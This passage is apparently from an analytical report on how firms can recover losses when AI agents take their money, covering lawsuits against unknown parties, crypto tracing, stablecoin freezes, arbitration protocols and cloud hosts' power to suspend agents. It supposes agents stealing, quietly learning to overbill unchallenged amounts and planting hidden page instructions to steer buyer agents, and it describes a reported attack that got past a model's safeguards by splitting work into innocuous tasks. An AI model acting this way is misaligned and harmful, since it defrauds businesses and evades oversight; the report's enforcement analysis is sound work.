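In AA, the defendants were "persons unknown" who had demanded bitcoin on two given dates, and persons unknown who controlled the specified coins. B could similarly describe its defendant as whoever operated the agent that emptied its wallet on a certain day. The description has to refer to a person or company, not the agent.

B also has to notify this person of the case, which lawyers call service. Bryan allowed the insurer to use email. In a later case, the claimant, a fraud victim named Fabrizio D'Aloia, had permission to send the papers by email and in a non-fungible token (NFT), a unique blockchain token. He sent the NFT to the accounts that had received his money. According to the law firm Travers Smith, the judge saw no objection.

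In *LCX AG v 1.274M U.S. Dollar Coin* (2022), the New York Supreme Court acted against defendants whose identity was unknown. LCX, a digital-asset company in Liechtenstein, had lost about $8 million in tokens and traced some of the proceeds to a wallet that held less than $1.3 million, about 16 per cent of the loss. Judge Andrea Masley froze the wallet's account on 3 June 2022. LCX's lawyers put the court papers on a web page, then created a token with a link to that page and sent it to the wallet. The token arrived on 6 June. By 15 June, 256 different visitors had clicked the link, and two lawyers had appeared for the unknown defendants. In August Masley ordered the lawyers' firm to name its client within 48 hours, because attorney-client privilege does not cover a client's identity.

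New York courts allow service by token only if ordinary service is impracticable. In *People of the State of New York v. Unknown Parties* (FindLaw), a 2025 case brought by the state's attorney general, officials had first tried fourteen telephone numbers and four email addresses. The English test is whether the method can reasonably be expected to reach everyone covered by the description of the defendants (Enyo Law, 2022). A token may fail that test if an AI agent runs the wallet. Scammers also send unsolicited tokens, so a careful agent might ignore them all, and its principal might never look. The 256 clicks in LCX's case don't prove that the defendants knew of the case, because anyone who inspected the wallet could have followed the link. The lawyers' appearance is much better evidence.

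### Why tracing failed in D'Aloia

D'Aloia's case went to trial in June 2024, and the result was much less encouraging for victims. According to the High Court of Justice's *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown* (2024), fraudsters had tricked him out of about £2.5 million in two stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. He sued several exchanges, including Bitkub in Thailand. By the trial, he claimed that 46,291 of his USDT, a dollar stablecoin issued by Tether, had ended up in a Bitkub wallet. Judge Richard Farnhill accepted that USDT was property and that there had been a fraud, but found that D'Aloia had not proved any of his tokens had reached Bitkub.

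The tokens had passed through several wallets that also held other people's money. One traditional way to decide whose money leaves a mixed account is "first in, first out", which treats the money that arrived first as the first to leave. D'Aloia's expert, Robert Moore, said he had used this rule, but he had not. One wallet held about 781,000 USDT when it received 183,000 that supposedly included D'Aloia's. About 50,000 then left, and another 505,000 came in. The next day 400,000 left. Under first in, first out, all 400,000 came from the old balance, yet Moore treated it as including D'Aloia's money.

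Moore had in fact ignored opening balances, other incoming payments and small withdrawals. Farnhill showed that Moore's result therefore depended on who had hired him. If he had been working for the owner of 500,000 USDT that arrived in the same wallet later that morning, the same method would have assigned the 400,000 to that owner instead. Moore also described his method in three contradictory ways, none of which explained an earlier step in which he traced a payment of about 1,000,000 USDT into a withdrawal of about 327,000.

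Farnhill would have accepted tracing through mixed wallets by a method other than first in, first out if the method had been sound, backed by evidence and fair to other victims. He also thought Tether's records might make it possible to follow individual tokens, but D'Aloia had offered no evidence from them. Bitkub had repeatedly let its customer exceed withdrawal limits, so it could not have relied on its good-faith defences, but that did not help D'Aloia once the tracing had failed.

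He claimed close to B's $50,000 from Bitkub, and the trial took five days, with two barristers and an expert on each side. An agent could make tracing even harder by splitting the tokens among hundreds of busy wallets, at very little cost. B can avoid some of this work if it can prove that A's agent took the tokens and that A is liable, because A then owes B the tokens' value wherever they went. B needs tracing only if it wants the tokens themselves or money from someone who received them later.

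### Actions against the asset

LCX named the stablecoins themselves as a defendant, but most of the ruling concerns how to reach the people who controlled them. Civil forfeiture goes further, because the government sues the property and a judgment can transfer ownership even if nobody ever finds the taker. In the United States, the government has to show that the assets are more likely than not the proceeds of crime, and anyone with an interest in them can contest this. The Justice Department used civil forfeiture in June 2025 to claim about $225 million in USDT that it linked to investment scams. Victims can ask for a share of the forfeited assets. In Britain, police have been able to ask a court to freeze and forfeit crypto-assets since 2024, and victims can apply for the return of their assets.

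Forfeiture seems well suited to cases where nobody can identify the agent's principal, but it depends on someone within the authorities' reach who can take control of the tokens, and on a public official who thinks $50,000 is worth the effort. If A's agent took the tokens on its own initiative, there may be no crime to base forfeiture on, although B could still have a civil claim.

### The smallest claim worth bringing

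Let C be what B spends on the case, p its chance of winning and r the share of the judgment that it can expect to collect. If each side pays its own costs, suing for a loss L makes financial sense only if

L > C / (pr).

The National Center for State Courts, a US research organisation, estimated in 2013 that taking a typical contract case through trial cost a median of about $91,000. Lawyers' rates have risen since. The table uses $91,000 for a case that goes through trial, an illustrative $15,000 for one that ends early because A settles or never responds, and an assumed 70% chance that B wins.

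| Share of the judgment that B collects | Smallest claim if the case ends early | Smallest claim after a trial |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $21,000 | $130,000 |
| 50% | $43,000 | $260,000 |
| 10% | $214,000 | $1,300,000 |

B's claim is therefore worth bringing only if the case ends early and A can pay at least half of what it owes. English courts usually make the loser pay much of the winner's costs, but this helps B only slightly, because B might not collect its costs from A and would have to pay A's if it lost. If each side spends $91,000, the loser owes 60 per cent of the other's costs, and B collects half of whatever A owes, the smallest claim worth bringing falls only from $260,000 to about $252,000.

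Official figures suggest that authorities can recover very little from criminals. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2018 that offenders owed $110 billion in federal restitution, and that prosecutors considered $100 billion of it uncollectible because the offenders could not pay. Europol estimated in 2016 that EU authorities finally confiscated only about 1 per cent of criminal profits. The American figure includes debts accumulated over many years, and the European one includes drug money that no victim was trying to recover. A civil claim against a solvent firm should recover a far larger share.

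B can spend its money in stages. Suppose a disclosure order costs $5,000 and has an even chance of revealing a solvent defendant. B spends another $10,000 only if it does, for a 70 per cent chance of recovering $50,000. B gains $7,500 on average this way, compared with $2,500 if it spends the full $15,000 whatever the order reveals. Disclosure orders are therefore valuable even to victims who end up dropping their claims.

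### When each loss is small

Now suppose A's agent overbills 10,000 firms by $500 each. Everyone knows who A is, and A still has the $5 million. English courts handle most claims up to £10,000 through a simplified procedure that people can use without a lawyer, and American states have similar small-claims courts. But preparing even a simple case could take a manager a day or two, so most victims will probably write off the $500.

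The probability q of a sanction must therefore include the chance that the victim sues at all. If only 2 per cent of the firms sue and all of them win, A would have to pay each of them a penalty of $24,500 on top of the $500 for the overbilling to be unprofitable. Ordinary civil claims don't carry penalties that large. An agent that learns from experience which amounts go unchallenged could learn to overbill by those amounts without anyone telling it to.

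Class actions can partly close the gap. One lawsuit can represent all 10,000 firms, and the lawyers can take their fee out of the $5 million. McCormack and Hoffman expect class actions over errors that agents repeat across thousands or even millions of transactions. Repetition makes these cases easier because the victims can use much of the same evidence. But the US Federal Trade Commission found in 2019 that, in the median consumer settlement, only 9 per cent of the people who received notice filed a claim. A marketplace that holds every firm's account could remove the need to file claims by crediting the money directly. A class action is less useful if thousands of different operators each take $500, because no single defendant then owes much.

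Public enforcers can sue even when each victim's loss is too small to justify a lawsuit. In the New York case, the attorney general acted for people whom fraudsters had persuaded to pay deposits for fake remote jobs. Many of the victims were recent immigrants with little money. The office had secured a freeze on about $2.18 million before it sued. Public enforcers can also pursue the companies behind the agents. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, accusing it of testing powerful models without adequate safeguards, after several alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents and models. But public enforcers can't pursue every case, and they are likely to favour those with large or conspicuous losses.

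An insurer that pays the victims can usually take over their claims against A. If it covers a few thousand of the 10,000 firms, it can combine claims that none of them would bring alone. But it can do this only for losses it has paid, and many business policies make the customer bear the first few thousand dollars of a loss. The insurer in AA had $950,000 at stake. For smaller losses, an insurer may find it cheaper to pay and raise its premiums than to pursue A.

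### Defendants who cannot pay

A defendant is judgment-proof if it has too few reachable assets to pay what a court awards. The economist Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a party whose assets are worth less than the harm it might cause has too little reason to be careful, because it can lose only those assets.

Suppose an operator's agent has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly taking $50,000, and supervision that costs $3,000 would cut that chance to 2 per cent. Supervision is worthwhile for society because it prevents $4,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, the operator is liable even if it was careful. An operator with $50,000 would then pay for supervision, but one with only $20,000 would not, because supervision would reduce its own expected loss by $1,600. In this example, strict liability gives only operators with at least $37,500 enough financial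 reason to pay for supervision.

Liability for negligence does somewhat better. If a court would excuse any operator that paid for supervision, spending the $3,000 removes the whole 10 per cent risk of being liable, so supervision is worth buying for anyone with at least $30,000. Shavell likewise found that negligence liability can give adequate incentives to some parties who could not pay for all the harm, but that it also fails once their assets are low enough.

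The problem could be common among AI agents, because the damage an agent can do depends on the accounts it can access, not on how much its operator owns. An individual with a laptop and a few thousand dollars might run an agent that can empty large wallets. A richer operator could put each agent in a separate company with almost no assets, and proving that the operator had abused the company form would add to C.

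### Insurance and bonds

A legislature could require every operator to carry liability insurance, as most countries do for drivers, so that victims would have someone to collect from. Whether this encourages operators to supervise their agents depends on whether the insurer can check for supervision. In the example above, an insurer that can check would charge about $5,000 without supervision and $1,000 with it, so even an operator with few assets would save money by supervising its agent. If the insurer can't check, the premium is the same either way, and supervision would save the operator nothing. Even a wealthy firm that would otherwise have paid for supervision might then stop. Shavell reached a similar conclusion about compulsory insurance in a 2005 article.

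AI agents produce detailed logs, which should make them easier to monitor than most drivers. But operators can change a model or its instructions overnight, and insurers know little about how often agents steal. Blycha and colleagues argue that if legislatures impose strict liability before operators have practical ways to manage and insure the risk, fewer firms will use agents. That would be a loss, though some of the agents kept out would have done more harm than good.

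A bond is money that an operator sets aside, or that a financial company guarantees, to pay victims. It puts the operator's own money at risk and doesn't require anyone to monitor the agent. But tying up $50,000 that could otherwise earn 8 per cent a year costs $4,000 a year, as much as the harm that supervision would prevent. Small honest operators may be unable to afford that. The amount also has to match what the agent can do, because a $50,000 bond gives little protection against an agent that can move $5 million. A sensible rule would let operators choose a smaller bond if they accept a lower spending limit that a marketplace or payment company enforces.

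Neither requirement works on an operator that ignores it. Britain compensates the victims of uninsured and untraced drivers through a fund that motor insurers pay for, and a similar fund could compensate the victims of unidentified agents. Law-abiding operators would pay for it, and it would not make the takers more afraid of being caught.

### Arbitration between agents

McCormack and Hoffman argue that commerce between agents needs its own legal infrastructure. According to AAA-ICDR's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, which summarises their paper, they don't expect the market to develop it on its own. Online shopping became dependable because businesses built systems for consent, accountability and enforcement around human customers. If agents trade without similar systems, courts will apply doctrines designed for people, and the results will probably be expensive, fragmented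 and hard to predict. McCormack and Hoffman want the companies that build these markets to agree on the rules in advance.

The argument against waiting for lawsuits is persuasive where firms only need to know which record of a deal counts, but less persuasive as a claim that existing law is inadequate. Hoffman himself observes that courts have adapted old doctrines to new technology case by case, and he and McCormack note that existing agency law could bind a company that ratifies its agent's contract. McCormack also heads an organisation that sells arbitration, which is a natural part of the infrastructure she recommends.

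Some of the technical work has started. *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* (Fisher and McCormack, 2026) proposes attaching legal information to agents' transactions. The related Legal Context Protocol (2026) would record the applicable law and the terms in a form that neither party controls. That would help B with its first step, proving what its agent agreed to. According to the project, there were more than twenty protocols for agent commerce in March 2026, and none of them deals with what happens when a transaction goes wrong.

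Separate proposals cover the dispute itself. *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025) specifies message formats that agents could use to file a complaint, submit evidence and receive an award. *ADRP* (IETF, 2026) is more cautious, because agents can flag a problem but only their principals can file a case. The principals choose a pool of arbitrators when they deploy an agent, and whoever files pays a fee that discourages frivolous claims. Silence counts as approval after a set time, so a firm that rarely checks its agent's work could lose a good claim. Both are individual proposals, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and not adopted standards.

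Arbitration could make much smaller claims worth bringing. If a case costs $1,500 and the marketplace holds a deposit large enough to pay the award, a firm with a 70 per cent chance of winning can sensibly pursue a claim above about $2,100. The parties can also choose an arbitrator who understands agents' logs. But arbitration requires consent, so it suits a dispute between two members of a marketplace over a badly done job, not a claim against an outsider who breaks in. In the United States, arbitration clauses can also forbid class actions, so a marketplace that adopted such a clause might remove the most practical remedy for 10,000 losses of $500 each.

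Using AI to decide the cases would cut costs further, but a commentary in Mealey's International Arbitration Report (2025) warns that parties may ask a court to set aside an award on the ground that the arbitrator improperly delegated the decision to an AI system. The commentary recommends that arbitration institutions always disclose how far AI was involved.

An arbitrator has no officers who can seize assets. If A refuses to pay, B has to ask a court to confirm the award and then collect it like any other judgment. B can avoid this if a gatekeeper, a private company that controls a service A needs, has agreed to carry out the award. This can work well, as it does for internet domain names. Registrars, the companies that register them, have agreed to transfer a disputed name when a panel orders it, unless the loser goes to court within ten business days. A marketplace could likewise agree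 to transfer credits and deposits when an arbitrator orders it. But if A has already moved the $50,000 to an outside exchange, B would still need a court to freeze the account, because the exchange is not a party to the arbitration and can generally ignore the arbitrator.

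## Payment systems as enforcers

A judge has to order someone else to return firm B's $50,000, but a company that runs a ledger can change the entries itself. It can refuse a transfer, hold it for review, reverse it afterwards or freeze the receiving account, all without a trial. It also doesn't need to know who firm A is, as long as it knows which account holds the money. The table ranks payment systems by how many of these powers anyone has over transfers and accounts.

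| System | Before the money moves | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Card payments | The buyer's bank can decline the payment | The banks can reverse it for months |
| Bank transfers | The sender's bank can refuse or delay it | The receiving bank can freeze what is left, but usually needs the recipient's consent or a legal ground to return it |
| Stablecoins | Nobody can normally stop a transfer from an address that the issuer has not yet blocked | The issuer can freeze the tokens, and some issuers can replace them |
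| Self-custodied tokens with no issuer, such as bitcoin | Nobody can stop it | Nobody can act unless the tokens reach an exchange or another intermediary |

The law can strengthen a weak payment system. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse consumers and very small firms, up to £85,000, when a fraudster tricks them into sending a domestic transfer. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so the receiving bank has a reason to keep fraudsters from opening accounts. Regulators designed the rules for cases where a human is deceived, and it is unclear whether they apply if the fraudster deceives only the customer's AI agent.

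### A disputed card purchase

Suppose B's agent pays A $500 by card for 50 hours of computing time, and the machine never works.

1. A's software sends the card details and the amount to A's bank, which passes them through the card network to B's bank. B's bank checks for signs of fraud and approves or declines the payment.
2. Over the next few days, the network moves the $500, less fees, from B's bank to A's bank, which pays A.
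3. B tells its bank that A did not deliver what it sold. Networks typically allow about 120 days for this. B's bank files a chargeback, which takes the $500 back from A's bank, and A's bank takes it from A.
4. A can accept the loss or send evidence, such as a log showing that B's agent used the machine.
5. If the banks still disagree, the network decides. The loser pays a fee of several hundred dollars, so a dispute over $500 will rarely get this far.

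If B wins and A has emptied its account, A's bank has to cover the loss. Banks that serve merchants therefore check them in advance and may hold back part of risky merchants' revenue. Courts offer no comparable protection to a victim whose defendant is judgment-proof. If B complains that a thief used its card, the loss usually falls on the online seller, or on B's bank if the bank confirmed the cardholder's identity during the purchase.

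A reversal only returns the money, but the networks also record how many of a merchant's sales end in disputes. A merchant with too many disputes faces fines and may lose its account, and a shared list of expelled merchants makes it hard to open another.

Dishonest buyers can also abuse chargebacks. B's agent could use all 50 hours and then falsely claim that the machine had failed. Filing costs the buyer almost nothing, so an agent could make thousands of such claims, and honest sellers would have to spend more on records to defend themselves.

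PYMNTS's *AI Agents Trigger New Payments Regulatory Questions* points out that card liability and the US rules on payment errors assume that a human starts the payment. Under the US rules for debit cards, consumers who give another person access to an account generally cannot call that person's transfers unauthorised until they have told the bank to stop them. If courts treat agents the same way, users will pay for many of their agents' mistakes. The debit card rules protect only consumers, so a firm like B depends on the network's rules and on its own contract with the bank.

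### What a payment mandate proves

A record of B's instructions makes it easier to settle whether B authorised the purchase. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to provide such a record, and PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* lists Mastercard and American Express among more than 60 supporters. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes standards for secure logins, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. The first version supports cards, and support for bank transfers and digital currencies is planned.

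AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses two signed records called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers what it may spend. When the user is absent, they work as follows:

1. B sets conditions, such as 50 hours of computing for at most $500, on a screen that ordinary software controls instead of an AI model. B's signature turns them into "open" mandates, which also contain the agent's public key.
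2. The agent finds an offer, and A signs a description of the order.
3. The agent signs "closed" mandates, which a hash ties to that exact order.
4. A's software checks the order against B's conditions on the goods, and B's payment provider checks the conditions on the payment. Either can reject it.
5. A and its payment processor return signed receipts.

The designers treat the agent itself as a potential attacker, so code with predictable results has to make every check. Other schemes record less. The protocol that OpenAI and the payment company Stripe introduced in 2025 replaces the card number with a token, as Mastercard's Agent Pay does, and limits the token to one seller, a maximum amount and an expiry date.

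A mandate is strong evidence that B gave permission, but it doesn't prove that A dealt honestly. If A promised a fast machine in the signed order and supplied a broken one, the order helps B because A cannot deny what it promised. Deception that stays within B's conditions is harder for B to challenge. Suppose A's web page contains hidden instructions for agents to ignore better offers, while the signed order accurately describes A's slow machine at $499. B authorised the purchase and A delivered what it described, so neither of the usual grounds for a chargeback applies.

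According to an earlier version of AP2, each payment network sets its own liability rules, and responsibility should nearly always fall on a user, merchant or card issuer. The current version leaves dispute resolution out of scope. The dispute protocol proposed to the IETF is based on the premise that a valid cryptographic proof does not show that anyone fulfilled the contract.

B could reduce the risk with narrower conditions, but code can check a price much more easily than quality. In one example from the earlier version, an agent is allowed to spend $1,000 on two concert tickets close to the main stage. A merchant who is unsure which seats would satisfy the user can ask the user to choose, which protects the user but makes the agent less convenient. A network could also make sellers bear the loss whenever they hide instructions for agents on their pages, since sellers can most easily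 prevent this deception.

### How issuers freeze stablecoins

A stablecoin is a program on a blockchain that records how many tokens each address holds. F-NEWS's *Nach dem Binance-Hack* explains how Circle, which issues the dollar stablecoin USDC, can block even a holder who has sole control of the key. Circle can put the address on a blocklist without the key or access to the holder's device. The program then rejects any transfer of USDC from that address, even one with a valid signature.

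Tether can go further with USDT by destroying the tokens at a frozen address and issuing the same number to the victim, which amounts to recovering stolen property without finding the thief. CoinTurk's *Tether, dondurulan USDT'lerin 1,28 milyar dolarını yeniden ihraç etti* reports that victims must first prove ownership, which can take months or years if it involves police investigations and courts in several countries.

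In late November 2026, Tether said it had frozen more than $7 billion in total, up from the figure of about $4.2 billion it had reported earlier. It had reissued $1.28 billion to victims and law enforcement, less than a fifth of that total. Some of the rest was frozen too recently to return, and some was never stolen. The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack* (2026) reports that Tether froze nearly $550 million linked to Iran that year, in line with US sanctions.

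Few owners regain control of a frozen address. According to CoinTurk, the analytics firm BitOK found that Tether had later released 19 per cent of the $482 million in USDT it froze on Ethereum in the year from May 2024, but only 1.2 per cent of the $403 million it froze the following year. These figures leave out replacement tokens, so they don't measure what victims recovered, and they don't show how many freezes were mistakes.

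### The Binance theft

The largest test of these powers so far came on 29 October 2026, when thieves took about $6.3 billion in tokens from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The National's *Binance receives Abu Dhabi court order to 'freeze' assets after $6.3bn heist* (2026) reports that the FBI blamed a North Korean state hacking unit. Binance said the thieves used fake job interviews and compromised an engineer's computer. They then used an internal AI tool to gain control of two other engineers' wallets. Humans directed this theft, so it is better evidence about payment systems than about how AI agents will behave.

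Tether says it froze more than $1.5 billion within 30 minutes. Circle froze about $1.1 billion.

| What happened to the tokens | Amount |
|---|---|
| Taken | About $6.3 billion |
| Frozen or intercepted by 31 October | About $2.85 billion |
| Still in wallets linked to the attack in late November | About $2.35 billion |
| Moved through services that mix different people's bitcoin | $149 million |
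| Returned to Binance | Not disclosed |

Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) attributes the third and fourth figures to the analytics firm Elliptic. Binance used its own reserves and insurance funds to restore its customers' balances, according to Financial Express' *$6.3-billion Binance crypto hack* (2026). It could afford to because the loss was only about 4.4 per cent of its reserves, by the estimate in The Block's *Binance* (2026). A small firm whose agent loses everything in its wallet has no such reserves to draw on.

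The kind of token mattered more than the size of the theft. According to *Stablecoins* (2026), which summarises the court file, more than half of the listed holdings were in dollar stablecoins and $1.42 billion was in bitcoin, which no issuer can freeze. The sources don't match exactly, since the file lists only $826 million in USDC, less than Circle froze.

On 18 November, Binance announced that a court in Abu Dhabi had granted a worldwide freezing order against the unknown thieves for up to $6.5 billion. The order also told 18 companies, including Circle, to maintain their existing freezes. The court planned to consider on 1 December whether the companies should hand the assets to Binance. Meanwhile, the US Justice Department asked a court for permanent ownership of more than $1.1 billion in USDC (Thompson, 2026, *DOJ Seeks Forfeiture of $1.1B in USDC Tied to Binance Hack*). Circle's freeze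 stopped the thieves from spending the tokens but did not settle who should receive them.

### Should issuers wait for a court?

The Abu Dhabi order came almost three weeks after the theft. By then, US investigators had seen the thieves converting stolen assets into ether, the Ethereum blockchain's main token, which no company can freeze. An issuer that had waited for the order would probably have found much less to freeze. This is a strong argument for freezing tokens before an order arrives when a large exchange reports a theft and the blockchain shows where the tokens went.

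The argument against freezing tokens is that the issuer acts without hearing from the holder. Daodu (2026), in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*, reports that some of the targeted wallets did not belong to the hackers. An honest trader could, for example, receive stolen tokens by selling ether to a thief. American law might protect the trader's right to keep them, but that right is of little use while the issuer blocks every transfer. According to EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, Tether has only ever removed 3.6 per cent of blocked addresses from its list.

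Stablecoin issuers differ on when they will freeze tokens. Tether often acts on a police request, while Circle's policy has traditionally required a legal order or a threat to the USDC network. Circle said it had coordinated the Binance freeze with law enforcement. A 2025 US statute requires stablecoin issuers to be able to carry out lawful orders to freeze tokens, but it doesn't settle what they should do before an order exists.

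A short freeze that expired unless a court extended it would answer much of the objection. An honest holder whose money was frozen by mistake would lose the use of it for a few days, whereas money lost to a missed theft may never be recovered. Whoever requested the freeze could also post a deposit to compensate the holder if the claim proved false. Without a deposit, A's agent could send a few stolen tokens to B's wallet and report B as the thief. Even a freeze of a few days would force an agent to stop working if it pays for its computing from the frozen wallet.

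### Takings that never pass through a payment system

A thief who swaps stablecoins for bitcoin or ether no longer holds anything the issuer can freeze, but an exchange can still block tokens that it holds for a customer. To get dollars, the thief has to find an exchange that doesn't check for stolen tokens or accepts them anyway. An AI agent may not need dollars. If it can buy computing power directly with ether, it can use stolen money without going through an exchange.

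An agent can steal things other than money. Suppose A's agent uses B's leaked password to run its own programs on B's cloud account. The payment system records only that B paid its cloud bill. If B disputes the charge, the loss may shift from B to the cloud provider, which is also innocent, but A still has the results of the computation.

Stolen data and account access raise the same difficulty. A payment for a stolen customer list may be reversible, but the buyer can keep a copy. If the thief uses the list instead of selling it, there is no payment to block. Payment systems are therefore better at stopping agents that want money than at stopping agents that can directly use what they take.

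### Whose side is the enforcer on?

In the guns-and-butter model, an enforcer can end most of the fighting but take most of what the parties gain from security in fees. In the earlier example, securing 90 per cent of output raised each party's consumption from 50 to 95. A fixed fee of 40 each would cut that to 55, which they would still prefer to anarchy.

Competition limits such fees when customers can choose another payment system in advance, but it doesn't help a victim who has already lost USDT, because only Tether can reissue it. CoinTurk cites a Bloomberg report that Tether's lawyers discussed reissue fees of up to 20 per cent in some cases. Tether says the fees help cover its legal and processing costs. Laura Clatworthy, a lawyer at Edwin Coe, objects that consumers in traditional finance expect full protection after a loss, with providers bearing most of the burden.

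Issuers also profit from delays in returning frozen funds, since they earn interest on the dollars behind a token whether or not its holder can move it. At 4 per cent, $1 billion in frozen tokens brings in $40 million a year. A court or regulator would be wise to set a deadline for returning the funds, though this incentive doesn't mean that Tether or Circle delays on purpose.

A gatekeeper can also punish people who have taken nothing. In 2010, without a court order, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks, which had published secret US documents. Iceland's Supreme Court later ruled that a local partner of Visa had to resume the payments. For AI agents, the more likely danger is commercial. A payment company that runs its own shopping agent could find reasons to decline purchases by its rivals' agents.

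A private enforcer can therefore end anarchy between two agents but start a new contest with both of them. Which effect is larger depends on whether it can keep what it freezes, whether customers can leave and whether a court can overrule it. A card network that decides a $500 dispute between strangers has little reason to favour either side. An issuer that charges a percentage has a stake in every case. B may have to spend money on lawyers to persuade it, as in a lawsuit, but the issuer, unlike a judge, also wants part of what is in dispute.

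### Bounded and permissionless markets

Two proposals for agent markets start from opposite views of gatekeepers. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) want people to design "sandbox economies", linked digital markets in which agents trade with one another. A sandbox affects the human economy only to the extent that its boundary is "permeable". They expect a highly permeable agent economy to emerge by default, and worry that a crisis in it could spread. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading appears to have caused a sudden collapse in share prices, as a precedent.

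One proposal is for agents to use a separate currency, with controls and some human oversight where people exchange it for ordinary money. Regulators could revoke an agent's credentials and might make it illegal to trade with unregistered agents. "Oversight agents" would monitor transactions that are too fast and numerous for humans to follow. A thief could still steal agent currency but might be unable to exchange it for ordinary money, much as a casino cashier can refuse to redeem stolen chips.

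In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) wants to end agents' dependence on human intermediaries. Agents would be "economic peers" that create their own identities, hold their own wallets and join a market without anyone's permission. He argues that because an agent cannot go to prison and has no bank account of its own, its trading partners need a mechanism other than the courts. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain, would hold the buyer's payment and release it when the seller's agent submits proof of the work. Agents would also deposit a stake, which they would lose if they failed to deliver.

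Xu's system protects a deal well when software can check the result, such as a calculation with a mathematical proof. The buyer cannot take the work and keep the money, and no court has to find either party. But Xu recognises that it is hard to prove to a blockchain what happened outside it, and a program cannot easily distinguish a careful market report from a careless one. The contract also protects only what the parties put into it. If A's agent steals the key to B's wallet and transfers money out, the blockchain will accept the transfer as B's own.

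Xu also brings some gatekeepers back. His safeguards include "circuit breakers", which let designated safety entities halt a dangerous agent's transactions. He would at first hold an agent's human sponsor liable, then shift gradually towards insurance and stakes. Whoever controls a circuit breaker has much the same power as a stablecoin issuer and can make the same mistakes. Xu also wants agents to rent computing power directly from its owners with cryptocurrency. That would free honest agents from banks and cloud companies, but it would also let a thief spend stolen tokens on computing power without going through an intermediary that could block the payment.

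No single operator can create the bounded market. Tomašev and colleagues describe permeability as the joint result of many people's choices, which makes it a collective action problem. If one marketplace uses a restricted currency while its rivals pay in ordinary stablecoins, honest agents may leave for the more convenient option. Tomašev and colleagues also write that a completely sealed sandbox would be useless, since agents have to buy things from people and ordinary businesses. But a thief might get stolen money out wherever agents can spend their earnings outside, so the protection depends on how well someone checks those exits.

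## Cloud providers and platforms as enforcers

Freezing an agent's money leaves it running, but the companies that supply its computing power, model or accounts can switch it off. Arbel and colleagues rely on this dependence in their A-corp proposal, writing that "An AI with no compute cannot even run." *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that governments require cloud companies to verify their large customers, log what they use and refuse anyone unverified, so that access to powerful computing becomes traceable and revocable.

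Suppose firm A's agent has begun to take credits from firm B. A host, meaning any company that supplies what the agent runs on, can stop it if four premises hold:

1. The host can see the taking, or B can prove it to the host.
2. The host can tell which customer is responsible.
3. The host has a reason to act.
4. The agent cannot carry on somewhere else.

### What a host can see

A company that runs the model for A receives every instruction and produces every answer, so it can search them for signs of fraud. A company that only rents a machine to A normally sees the bill, the amount of computing and the volume of traffic, but not what A's programs are doing.

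In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a case that shows how much a model's host can do to stop misuse. In mid-September it noticed suspicious use of its coding tool, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had aimed the tool at about thirty targets, getting past the model's safeguards by dividing the attack into small tasks that looked harmless and by posing as a security firm. Anthropic ended the campaign over the next ten days, closing the accounts and warning the organisations affected, but the group had already broken into a few targets. If the group had divided the tasks between two companies' models, neither company would have seen the whole attack.

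False invoices are harder to spot than break-ins, because an invoice for work that A's agent never did can look exactly like an honest one. Only B knows that nobody did the work, so the host needs a complaint from B, who may not know where to send it. If the agent runs on a rented machine, public registers show which company owns its internet address, but not which company's model it uses.

Hosts could also look for unusual computing patterns without reading any content. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) doubts that misuse would stand out enough for this to work, and questions whether monitoring content on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable.

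Records of past use can help B even if nobody was watching at the time, but hosts don't keep them for long. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and approved customers can have their content excluded from the logs or have nothing retained. Google's cloud service keeps such logs for 90 days by default and 60 days for certain powerful models. A firm that checks its accounts once a quarter could discover a taking after the host has deleted the relevant logs. US investigators can require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days and can renew the request once. B has no such power, so it needs either a court order or the host's cooperation.

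The logs lead to an account, but the account may not reveal who A is. A thief may have opened it with a stolen card or taken over someone else's account. *Beyond Training* distinguishes the account checks that hosts make now from the fuller identity checks that regulators require of banks. Many agents also reach a model through another company's app. The model host's customer is then the app company, and only that company can say which of its users was A.

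### Why a host would act

Hosts' contracts give them ample power over their customers. Amazon's cloud terms, for example, forbid illegal and fraudulent use. When Amazon receives a complaint, it notifies the customer and asks for an answer within 24 hours. If none comes, it may block the machines involved or suspend the account. This procedure works well when an intruder has taken over a customer's machine, because the customer wants to fix the problem too. But a dishonest customer accused of sending fake invoices can reply that they were genuine, and Amazon's staff have no easy way to check.

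The host also has more reason to please A, which pays it every month, than B, which pays it nothing. If B has lost $500 and an employee would need half a day to study the evidence, the host loses money by investigating. Its main commercial reason to act is that other networks may retaliate. Mail server operators share lists of addresses that send spam and reject traffic from them, so a host that tolerates spammers soon gets complaints from honest customers whose mail is blocked. Nobody keeps an equally influential list of hosts whose customers' agents send false invoices. Some "bulletproof" hosts even advertise that they ignore complaints.

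### How quickly an agent can return

Even a prompt suspension may achieve little if the agent can restart elsewhere. Suppose each host takes T days to suspend the agent, which then needs D days to restart on another host. The agent runs for a fraction T/(T + D) of the time.

| Days until suspension | Days to return | Time the agent is running |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 91% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
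| 1 | 10 | 9% |

Suspending an agent makes taking unprofitable only if each restart costs more than the agent can take before it is suspended again. If the agent takes $100 a day and a restart costs $500, the hosts have to find and suspend it within five days each time. A restart cost of that size would not deter an agent that takes $10,000 on its first morning.

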